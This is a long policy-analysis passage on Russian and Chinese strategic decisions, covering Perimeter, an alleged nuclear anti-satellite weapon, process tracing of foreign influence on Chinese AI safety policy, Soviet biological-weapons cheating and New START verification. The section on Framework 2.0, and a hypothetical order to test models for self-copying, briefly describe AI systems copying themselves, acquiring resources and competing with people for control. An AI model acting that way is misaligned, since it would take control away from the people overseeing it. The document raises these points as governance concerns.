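There is little evidence about Perimeter's current condition. Karakaev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said it still worked and that engineers had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of the Security Council, mentioned the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Outsiders can learn something about Russian threats from his remark, but it isn't evidence about the equipment.

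The best physical clue is a missile regiment at Yurya, east of Moscow. Kristensen and colleagues think that its missiles carry no warheads and serve as a backup transmitter for launch codes, and that a newer model, Sirena-M, recently replaced the old equipment. The missiles' role closely resembles the last step in Yarynich's account, so it is reasonable to guess that Sirena-M belongs to Perimeter or its successor. But such missiles could also pass on an order from a living president, so they don't prove that the sensors and the bunker crew still exist. Any claim that AI has a role in the system is speculation.

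### The alleged nuclear weapon in orbit

In February 2024, House Intelligence Committee chairman Mike Turner asked for the release of secret information about a "serious national security threat". The White House confirmed the next day that Russia was developing a troubling anti-satellite weapon. According to The Space Review, it also said it had no evidence that Russia had decided to go ahead with anything in space.

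Anonymous officials supplied most of the early details, and some of their accounts conflicted. NBC's sources described a nuclear-powered device rather than a bomb, which led to speculation about Ekipazh, a Russian project for a satellite with a reactor. In May 2024 a senior Pentagon official, John Plumb, told Congress that the concern was a nuclear weapon in space. Putin had already denied any such plan.

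Much of the public argument is about Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. It orbits at an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, in a region that contains little besides dead satellites. Russia says the satellite tests how electronics and materials withstand radiation. *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?* (Schneider and Süß, 2025) describes American officials' objection that the radiation there is too weak to justify such tests. It also cites American press reports, based on government sources, that the satellite carries a dummy warhead.

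But an analyst told Breaking Defense (2024) that the orbit would also suit a radar satellite that observes the Earth, so the orbit is weak evidence for a weapon. The satellite may have stopped working by April 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that tracking companies had seen it spin erratically several times over the previous year.

Schneider and Süß consider it apparently certain that Russia has a nuclear anti-satellite programme, although they think Cosmos 2553 itself is not a live weapon. Outsiders should probably be a little less sure that the programme exists, because the strongest evidence is American intelligence that the public cannot examine. Stein writes that Russia decided to test a nuclear-armed satellite in orbit, which goes well beyond what officials have said in public.

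Stein provides good evidence of a motive, from articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. The articles treat Starlink and other Western commercial satellites as military targets because they help Ukraine. They suggest blinding satellites with lasers, striking ground stations, jamming Starlink from nearby orbits and releasing clouds of material in the air to block its signals. None of the measures against Starlink that Stein summarises is nuclear. The articles show that Russian officers want a way to defeat large groups of satellites, but not that they want a nuclear weapon for this purpose.

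Schneider and Süß report that a nuclear explosion in low orbit would destroy satellites within about 80 kilometres. They cite an American government study which found that radiation from a small weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons would immediately affect 5 to 10% of all satellites in space. The US government expects low orbit to be unusable for a year afterwards, which some experts consider optimistic. The explosion would damage Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones.

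This is one reason to doubt that Russia would use such a weapon except in desperation. Russia also has less drastic options. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons that Russia launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Specialists also disagree about a separate allegation that Russia is developing a weapon to attack Starlink. In PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said "I don't buy it", partly because such a weapon would harm Russia's own satellites. Christopher Horner, a Canadian general, called the allegation "not implausible".

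Almost nothing is public about who in Moscow supports the nuclear programme. Schneider and Süß ask whether Russia only wants to keep the option open or has already committed to deployment. If it has not committed, outsiders can still try to influence the decision, and Beijing may have more say than Washington. Schneider and Süß see signs that China, which has many satellites to lose, would be interested in a broad diplomatic rejection of nuclear weapons in orbit.

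### Which channels to the leadership survive

In the 1980s, Soviet officials who disagreed about arms control could argue regularly in a working group known as the Big Five. Its members came from the Central Committee, the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission. Scientists such as Yevgeny Velikhov also had access to Mikhail Gorbachev. They told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat Reagan's missile shield, so the Soviet Union did not need to build its own.

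Gorbachev could also partly restrain a weapons programme by order. In 1987 Soviet engineers were preparing to launch Polyus, a test version of the laser platform. Stein reports that Gorbachev forbade all testing of its laser and targeting systems. The launch still went ahead, but the craft turned too far, fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

Velikhov's circle of scientists argued for restraint on the grounds that Russia could counter missile defence cheaply. Their influence has ended, but Putin still uses the idea, now to justify Burevestnik instead of restraint.

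Several channels closed after the invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022 the Russian authorities shut the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank where Russian and Western arms control specialists had worked together. The American government began winding down scientific cooperation with Russian state institutes that June. CERN, the European physics laboratory, ended its agreements with Russia in November 2024.

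Contact has also become dangerous for scientists. In 2022 the security service arrested Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, specialists in high-speed flight at an institute in Novosibirsk, and courts later sentenced them to 14 and 15 years for treason. Colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and conference talks for secrets beforehand. A physicist who wanted to take on Velikhov's role today would have to consider that showing a slide that is legal now might later be treated as treason.

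Some Russian institutes still publish and meet foreigners, and Pugwash still has Russian members. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank with close links to the state, published an account of the Burevestnik missile after the October test, relying largely on official statements that it had performed as promised. Such institutes can explain how Moscow wants others to see a weapon, but there is little sign that they can question whether to build it. Specialists who can speak freely often live abroad, like Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces from Geneva. They understand the system well but have no obvious way to get a proposal into it.

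Official contact depends heavily on a few envoys. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's representative for investment and economic cooperation, said during a visit to the United States in October 2025 that the American government had received details of the Burevestnik test. Dmitriev can carry a message between the two presidents, but he has no background in nuclear weapons and would need someone else to supply the technical knowledge.

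### What the evidence supports on each question

| Subject | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | The doctrine of November 2024 | Three briefcases, and a second signature on Putin's order | Whether Belousov or Gerasimov would ever refuse to sign |
| Putin's advisers | Offices, appointments and televised meetings | A small circle settles the largest questions | Who can change Putin's mind, and how accurate his information is |
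| Drones and battlefield AI | Volunteer workshops, Rubikon and a new drone branch | Units and firms often move faster than the ministry | How often Russian drones choose targets without a person |
| Human control | Russia's refusal to discuss degrees of control, and Karakaev's statement of 2024 | Most Russian experts want people to decide on nuclear use | Whether that would change if AI became reliable |
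| Burevestnik and Poseidon | The 2018 announcement, the fatal accident of 2019 and a probable base | Fear of missile defence, hopes of saving money and lobbying by designers | Who first proposed the weapons, and whether they work as claimed |
| Perimeter | Yarynich's account, and Karakaev's confirmation in 2011 | Sirena-M may be part of it | Whether the sensors and bunker crew remain, and when the system is on |
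| Nuclear anti-satellite weapon | American accusations, Russian denials and the orbit of Cosmos 2553 | A development programme exists | Who supports it, and whether Putin has decided to deploy it |
| Channels to the leadership | Closed institutes, treason cases and Dmitriev's visits | Scientists have much less influence than in the 1980s | Whether any technical expert can still bring Putin a foreign idea |

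## How to tell whether outside influence caused a change

Outsiders who can't tell whose advice Putin or Xi takes will also struggle to tell why either government changed a policy. Suppose Beijing orders companies to test whether their AI models can copy themselves to other servers, a year after Chinese and Western scientists discussed such tests at a hotel in Singapore. The scientists may have caused the order, but there are at least five possible explanations:

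1. Outside influence. Chinese participants took the idea home and persuaded the regulator.
2. Domestic learning. Chinese engineers had already found the problem in their own laboratories.
3. Reaction to an event. A Chinese model copied itself, and this alarmed officials.
4. Pursuit of status. Beijing wanted the standing of a country with advanced safety rules.
5. Tactical display. Beijing wanted to look careful, perhaps to weaken the case for chip controls, and never meant to enforce the order.

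Several of these can be true at once. If foreigners set up a club and Beijing changes a policy to join it, Beijing's motive is status, but it would not have changed the policy without the foreigners.

The three real cases below are all Chinese, because Russia has made few recent changes that foreign experts could claim credit for.

### What counts as evidence

Process tracing is a way of testing a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, which are easy to apply to the Singapore meeting:

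- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. For example, a Chinese participant might have praised the tests in an article after the meeting.
- A hoop test can eliminate an explanation but can't confirm it. If the regulator had finished drafting the order before the scientists met, the meeting did not cause it.
- A smoking gun strongly supports one explanation, though its absence does not refute that explanation. The order might repeat an arithmetic mistake from the scientists' discussion paper, which Chinese engineers working alone would hardly have made.
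- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this in politics, but several together sometimes can.

The same fact can belong to different tests, depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the police suspect a timid man of a savage killing. His timidity clears him only if timid people never kill. Otherwise it makes his guilt less likely. Similarly, a Chinese order that cites no foreign source is very weak evidence against outside influence, because Chinese officials often have reason not to credit foreigners. It would be strong evidence if they always credited them.

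### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

In an illustrative example, an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the Singapore dialogue caused the order. The observer then learns that participants briefed the regulator a month before the order came out. Such a briefing is 60% likely if the dialogue caused the order and 40% likely if it did not, since experts regularly brief regulators. The chance that the briefing took place and the dialogue caused the order is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the chance that the briefing took place and something else caused the order is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The observer's estimate should therefore rise to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%.

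Suppose the observer had found the copied mistake instead. There is a 30% chance of finding it if the dialogue caused the order, since officials might have corrected it, and a 2% chance if the dialogue did not. The same calculation gives 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.016), or about a 79% probability that the dialogue caused the order. The mistake is the less likely of the two findings, but it is much better evidence because it would so rarely appear without the dialogue's influence.

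If a thorough search of the drafts finds no copied mistake, the estimated probability that outside influence caused the change should fall from 20% to about 15%. If nobody outside the regulator has seen the drafts, no such search has happened, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

People can easily fool themselves with these numbers. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence, nine for a hypothesis and three against. One of the nine is a secret memo, which the researcher judges to be 50 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The researcher gives each of the other items a factor of five for or against the hypothesis. Multiplied together, these factors favour the hypothesis by 156,250 to 1. A more cautious colleague uses a factor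 of 2 for the memo and 1.5 for each other item, and gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

They propose counting the items of evidence instead of grading them. They compare how probable a nine-to-three split would be if most of the existing evidence favoured the hypothesis with how probable it would be if at least half favoured its rival. Their two formulas give ratios of about 3 to 1 and 21 to 1 in the hypothesis's favour. An observer who initially gave the hypothesis a 20% chance would raise that to between 41% and 84%, depending on the formula, which is more defensible than near certainty. But the count itself can be biased. A dialogue organiser's files will contain far more flattering documents than unflattering ones, so a researcher who relies on them may count nine favourable items where a fair search would have found five. López and colleagues suggest checking how much bias of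 this kind would overturn a conclusion.

Fairfield (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, accepts that nobody can assign such probabilities unambiguously, and recommends the method partly because it shows where scholars disagree. Two people who argue about whether a dialogue "mattered" may find that they differ only on one fact they could look up, such as how often experts brief regulators.

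### The AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best candidate for a change that outsiders caused. Sheehan attributes its creation to foreign contacts telling China that it would need a safety institute to be considered for an international network. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

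The order of events is consistent with outside influence. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit China attended. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites on which they claimed to represent the institute. The Chinese association appeared in Paris in February 2025.

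Chinese concern about AI safety is older than the foreign institutes. Some Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, and in 2021 a science ministry document called for AI to stay under human control. In July 2024 the Party's leadership set a goal of building a system for supervising AI safety. Domestic learning could therefore explain why China might want a safety body.

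A wish for safer models at home explains much less well why China got the kind of AI safety body it did. A government that mainly wanted that would presumably have given the body testers, a budget and some authority. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff or a separate budget, and the website was only in English. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes the body as a loose network without a secretariat, whose main function would probably be to represent China in talks with foreign institutes.

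These facts suggest that China wanted to be included in the international discussion, and Singer and colleagues think this was probably the government's main reason for backing the association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch the same way. In November 2024, before the launch, a Tsinghua University centre headed by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who later became the association's public champion, previewed the network's first meeting. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) warned that Western countries might build an exclusive technical bloc, so the fear of exclusion was already real before the launch. All 19 of the preview's references are in English, so foreign thinking was clearly reaching the centre too.

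Two things count against the simplest version of this story. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that China would look like a follower if it copied a British and American model, and might still be turned away. A government concerned only with status might have stayed out. The wish to attend the network's November 2024 meeting also can't fully explain the association, which launched three months after the network had met without China. The Paris summit gave China another occasion for the launch, and Sheehan notes that China had received an early leader-level invitation to it.

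The witnesses' accounts also warrant some skepticism. People who helped build the association have reason to credit their own skill and foreign connections for it. Sheehan works at the same think tank as Singer and commented on a draft of the study by Singer and colleagues, so the two accounts may share informants.

Even so, outsiders probably did cause this change. Without the foreign institutes, China would have had nothing to build a counterpart to, and little apparent reason to launch an English-language network in Paris. Foreigners achieved this mostly by creating something that China did not want to be left out of. They may have had a more practical effect on Chinese companies. After AI developers at a summit in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds for their models, a Chinese industry alliance drew up its own version of the commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek,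 Alibaba and Tencent.

### Loss of control in Framework 2.0

In September 2025, two bodies under China's cyberspace regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to AI risks and ways of reducing them. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes a passage from it that describes an AI system suddenly becoming much more intelligent, acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. Western scientists had been warning about this for years, so they may have influenced the passage.

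*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) provides good evidence against the view that China's AI risk framework was mainly for show abroad. The regulator released the second version during China's own cybersecurity week, although it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. The first version, released in 2024, led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Ten days after the second version appeared, the standards body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The official English translation is slightly more consistent with a framework meant for show, but foreign companies and standards experts would want a translation anyway.

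Separating outside influence from domestic learning and reaction to events is much harder. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator attributes the framework's update to a year of rapid technical change. Officials would probably have said this whatever the real reason, but the content supports their explanation. The new version deals at length with downloadable models, which Chinese companies had released in large numbers since the previous version.

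The 2024 version had also already mentioned loss of control, in the form of AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. The 2025 version made the subject more prominent. It put human control first in a list of principles for trustworthy AI and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Anyone who credits a foreign dialogue with the change therefore has to explain why the subject became more prominent.

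Framework 2.0's language about monitoring and emergency response has a plausible Chinese source. In April 2025, the official summary of the Politburo's study session on AI called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and drafters in Chinese ministries pay close attention to such summaries. But foreign ideas may have helped shape the Politburo's views. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind the safety association may have influenced China's leaders, and those experts had spent years talking to foreigners.

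Similar vocabulary is weak evidence of outside influence. Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" in AI, which suggests that the concept came from abroad, but people can use the same phrase for different concerns. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tend to appear close together in American, European and Chinese AI policy texts. "Safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" in the American texts, while the equivalent Chinese word, *anquan*, which also means security, was most closely tied to "stability". The result depends partly on which documents Guo and Zhang chose, but it is a good reason not to treat a familiar term in a Chinese document as proof that a foreign argument influenced it.

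Speeches are even weaker evidence. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group worried about advanced AI, lists this among signs that China wants to coordinate. The speech may be such a sign, but we would expect speeches like it under any of the five explanations. Meanwhile, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major think tank with ties to the Chinese state has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term.

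Recent technical change and orders from above are the best-supported explanations for the new emphasis in Framework 2.0. Foreign scientists probably contributed to the general ideas behind it, but no public evidence connects a particular meeting or paper to the text.

### A funder's claim about the nuclear statement

The third case is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons. In *What happens when war gets automated?*, Founders Pledge says it is proud to have funded US–China AI dialogues that "preceded" the commitment. A few paragraphs later, it goes further and calls the commitment "the product of years of patient, often boring work".

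The first claim is easy to accept, but it is almost no evidence about cause. Unofficial dialogues on AI had been running for years, so almost any US–China agreement on the subject would have come after one. That order of events is equally likely under every explanation of the Lima statement, so a 20% belief in any one of them should stay at 20%.

The second claim needs evidence that the dialogues affected the statement, and the existing evidence is suggestive at best. Founders Pledge granted $100,000 for a US–China AI dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution. Brookings runs its dialogue with Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, so participants had a plausible route to the Chinese foreign ministry. They also worked out shared meanings for terms such as "autonomy". This passes a hoop test, since the right people were discussing a related subject beforehand.

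The other explanations also pass the test. If the State Department's public request of May 2024 persuaded Beijing, the change did come from outside influence, but from a government rather than a dialogue. Or Beijing may have held this view all along and seen the sentence as an easy way to end a summit well. No public record shows who proposed the sentence. An observer who began at 20% has little reason to go above the 27% that the briefing justified in the Singapore example.

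The funder deserves less credit than the dialogue itself, because the dialogue might have found the money elsewhere. If there was a 50% chance of that, a 27% chance that the dialogue made the difference becomes roughly a 14% chance that the grant did. That could still be an excellent use of $100,000, and Founders Pledge could say so without claiming more credit.

### What studies of many cases add

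Process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect, but IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A funder who wants to know how much dialogues help on average has to compare many of them, which few researchers have tried to do.

Tobias Böhmelt found a 1.2-fold advantage for official mediation accompanied by unofficial talks, but this could be entirely a selection effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, half are easy, with a 60% chance of settlement, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Organisers prefer promising cases, so they add unofficial talks to 30 easy disputes and 20 hard ones. On average, 22 of those 50 disputes settle, compared with 18 of the other 50, which consist of 20 easy disputes and 30 hard ones. The ratio is about 1.2 even though the talks had no effect.

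Founders Pledge points out that the parties can skew the comparison too, since those who badly want a settlement may invite every kind of help. A study of mediation also applies only loosely here, because mediators work with two sides that have agreed to look for a settlement, while a foreign expert in Beijing may be raising a danger that the government does not recognise.

Supporters of dialogue also cite research on contact between groups, which began with studies of racial prejudice in places such as student dormitories. A 2006 meta-analysis of many such studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in prejudice between people (0.215² ≈ 0.046). Some of the correlation may also exist because less prejudiced people are more willing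 to mix.

Founders Pledge doubts many of the measures of prejudice in these studies, although the better-designed measures tended to show larger effects. It decided not to rely on this research. That seems right. A Chinese colonel can come to like American colleagues and still believe that China needs more missiles, so prejudice may not be the obstacle.

Self-promotion distorts the record further. Organisers publicise the meetings that came before an agreement and seldom write about the ones that led nowhere, and their next grant may depend on appearing successful. Pugwash's Soviet organisers had the same incentive in 1972. Governments have the opposite incentive, since officials would rather not admit that foreigners gave them an idea. Researchers will therefore tend to overestimate outside influence if they interview only organisers and underestimate it if they read only official documents.

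### What would settle the three cases

| Case | Records to look for | People to interview | What would count against outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Development Association | The government's approval papers and the competing bids from Beijing and Shanghai | Members of the losing groups, who have no success to defend | A Chinese proposal for a similar body from before the first foreign institutes |
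| Framework 2.0 | Successive drafts, with the experts' comments | Drafters from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei | Instructions to add the new passages that cite only the Politburo session or Chinese test results |
| The Lima statement | The first draft of the sentence, and both governments' preparatory papers | American and Chinese negotiators, separately | For the dialogues, a draft taken directly from existing American policy. For any foreign influence on Beijing, an earlier internal Chinese rule to the same effect |

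The American records from Lima will probably become available first. Anyone can request papers from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, although officials may keep classified ones closed for longer. The Chinese drafts may stay secret for decades. Evangelista got into the Moscow archives only because the Soviet state had collapsed. Dialogue organisers can deposit their dated minutes and discussion papers with a library now, under seal if necessary, so that historians can compare the wording with the official drafts when those appear.

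## Whether commitments are kept and can be checked

A promise from Moscow or Beijing lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if the government keeps it. Verification means checking, by inspection, satellite, sensor or other means, that a state keeps its promise. Promises range from easy to almost impossible to verify. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is the best-documented case of a state breaking an unverified promise.

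### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to make or keep germs or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful purpose, and to destroy any weapons they already have or convert them to peaceful use. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia inherited the Soviet Union's veto.

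In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian work. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes it as a cover for research, development and production of biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected, estimated that the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He may have exaggerated, but foreign inspectors later found signs of large-scale production.

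The Soviet leadership knew about the programme. Alibek wrote that Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for it in 1986. Firmer evidence comes from a memo about it that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev in May 1990. A Central Committee official kept a copy, which historians have since read. Many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad apparently knew nothing about the programme, so a foreigner who asked one of them about biological weapons could have received a sincere but false answer.

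### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no right to inspect the site.

Contact between experts did not expose the lie. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Richard Nixon to give up biological weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet collapse, he took a team to the city. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that the deaths followed the wind, which would not have happened if the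 cause had been meat from a market. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line.

### How the inspections failed

Western governments had collected worrying intelligence for years, but they acted only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit.

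Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed. The two sides first spent months negotiating team sizes, vaccinations and recording rules, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the team toured four institutes in January 1991, officials kept it out of some rooms by inventing quarantine rules. At one institute, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

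Soviet experts visited four American sites that December. They found derelict equipment from the programme Nixon had ended in 1969 and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. Alibek, who was in the delegation, later wrote that the trip had convinced him the Americans had no programme.

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. No superpower had ever admitted such a complete violation of an arms control treaty. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. They also planned working groups on subjects such as converting factories to civilian use. Only the visits to non-military sites took place.

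A British minister told the UK Parliament in 1999 that officials had visited four Russian facilities on trips in October 1993 and January 1994. At two of them, the visitors and their hosts could not agree on where the site ended, because other suspicious organisations shared the grounds. The Russians offered access to these organisations only if the visitors gave up visiting another site, and they never opened a military laboratory to the visitors.

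Russia also insisted on visits in return, including to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. New rules limited visits to two days. Britain and the United States found Russia's account of its past work inadequate, and the talks lost momentum. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer. Kelly blames Russian secrecy for much of the failure, but also a lack of resolve on all sides.

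The visits still confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites, produced evidence of Soviet violations up to 1991, and led to the destruction of some equipment. Several plants switched to civilian work, though Russia's economic crisis might have forced them to do so anyway.

Negotiators meanwhile spent years on a protocol that would have added checks to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, and Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) reports that, less than two hours before a conference that December was due to close, the American delegation proposed abolishing the negotiating group. Washington argued that the protocol could not verify compliance. Klotz (2019) replies that the protocol's main goal was transparency.

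### Why Moscow cheated

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought Washington was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. If those hints affected Soviet policy, outside influence made it more dangerous. But officials who really feared an American programme should have welcomed Alibek's impression that there was none, and by his account his superiors wanted a report that one existed.

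Institutional interest explains more. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist in the Academy of Sciences, told military and Party leaders that modern genetics could produce new weapons. His proposal also brought money to a science that Stalin's government had badly damaged. Ovchinnikov took Evangelista's route to influence, in which a scientist with access persuades the leadership of a closed state, but he used it to promote weapons. Once the programme employed tens of thousands of people, its managers had careers to protect.

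The absence of inspection made cheating easy, but it cannot be the whole cause of the Soviet violation, because Britain and the United States were not inspected either and there is no good evidence that either rebuilt an offensive programme. Comparison with another Soviet violation suggests that the absence of inspection did affect how long the cheating lasted. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow gave a false explanation for years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The biological programme had started a decade before the radar was spotted, and it continued after Moscow admitted the radar violation.

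Most likely, scientists and officers wanted the programme, suspicion of the Americans helped them justify it, and the lack of inspectors let them keep it.

### What Washington alleges now

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers conduct in 2024. It uses "violation" for a breach that the U.S. government considers established and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law are uncertain.

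Russia is in the first category. The State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and still runs an offensive one. The public evidence includes costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weapons, and Russia's omission of its military sites from every annual declaration. These facts show secrecy, but a renovated laboratory could also serve defence, and any stronger evidence is classified.

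The allegations against China are weaker than those against Russia. The State Department thinks China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but says it lacks the information to tell whether China got rid of it. It is also concerned about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. The department's report finds no violations by the United States, so it is one party's case against its rivals rather than an independent judgment.

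Russia denies the charge and has made a similar one. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of doing biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and used both of the convention's complaint procedures. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a formal meeting of the convention's members ended without agreement on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten council members abstained.

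China says that it has never had such weapons and that it complies with the convention. But The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused for a second year to meet Americans about the matter.

A newer dispute concerns nuclear tests, which both countries have promised not to carry out. The Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 2026 that China had held a secret test in 2020. Washington has also accused Russia of small undeclared tests. When China faced similar charges in 2020, a foreign ministry spokesman responded the next day that it remained committed to the test ban treaty, according to *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020). *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run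 China Daily, credits China's thirty years without testing to "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

Seismometers detect large nuclear tests anywhere in the world, but a small explosion in a big underground cavity shakes the ground much less. American scientists recently set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such muffled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Until they can recognise them reliably, outsiders will find it hard to confirm or refute an accusation about a very small test.

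### What New START let each side check

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also gave each side several ways to check on the other:

- Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with an identifying number for each.
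- They notified each other when weapons moved or changed status.
- Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it, which the host could cover to keep their design secret.
- Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

Choosing missiles at random gave even a small number of inspections a good chance of catching cheating. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Inspecting one missile would have had a 10% chance of finding the cheating, inspecting ten a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and inspecting twenty an 88% chance. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, so inspectors could not check those.

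The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect its limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

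American satellites could still count Russian silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* quotes a US government warning of "significant gaps in our ability to monitor Russia's actions".

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump never formally answered, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day DiNanno rejected its limits because they did not curb Russia's whole arsenal and left out China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said "I know of no such agreement" when asked about an informal deal to respect the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

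Two Cold War agreements had survived as of the State Department's 2025 report. Under them, Moscow and Washington warn each other before they launch long-range missiles or hold major bomber exercises.

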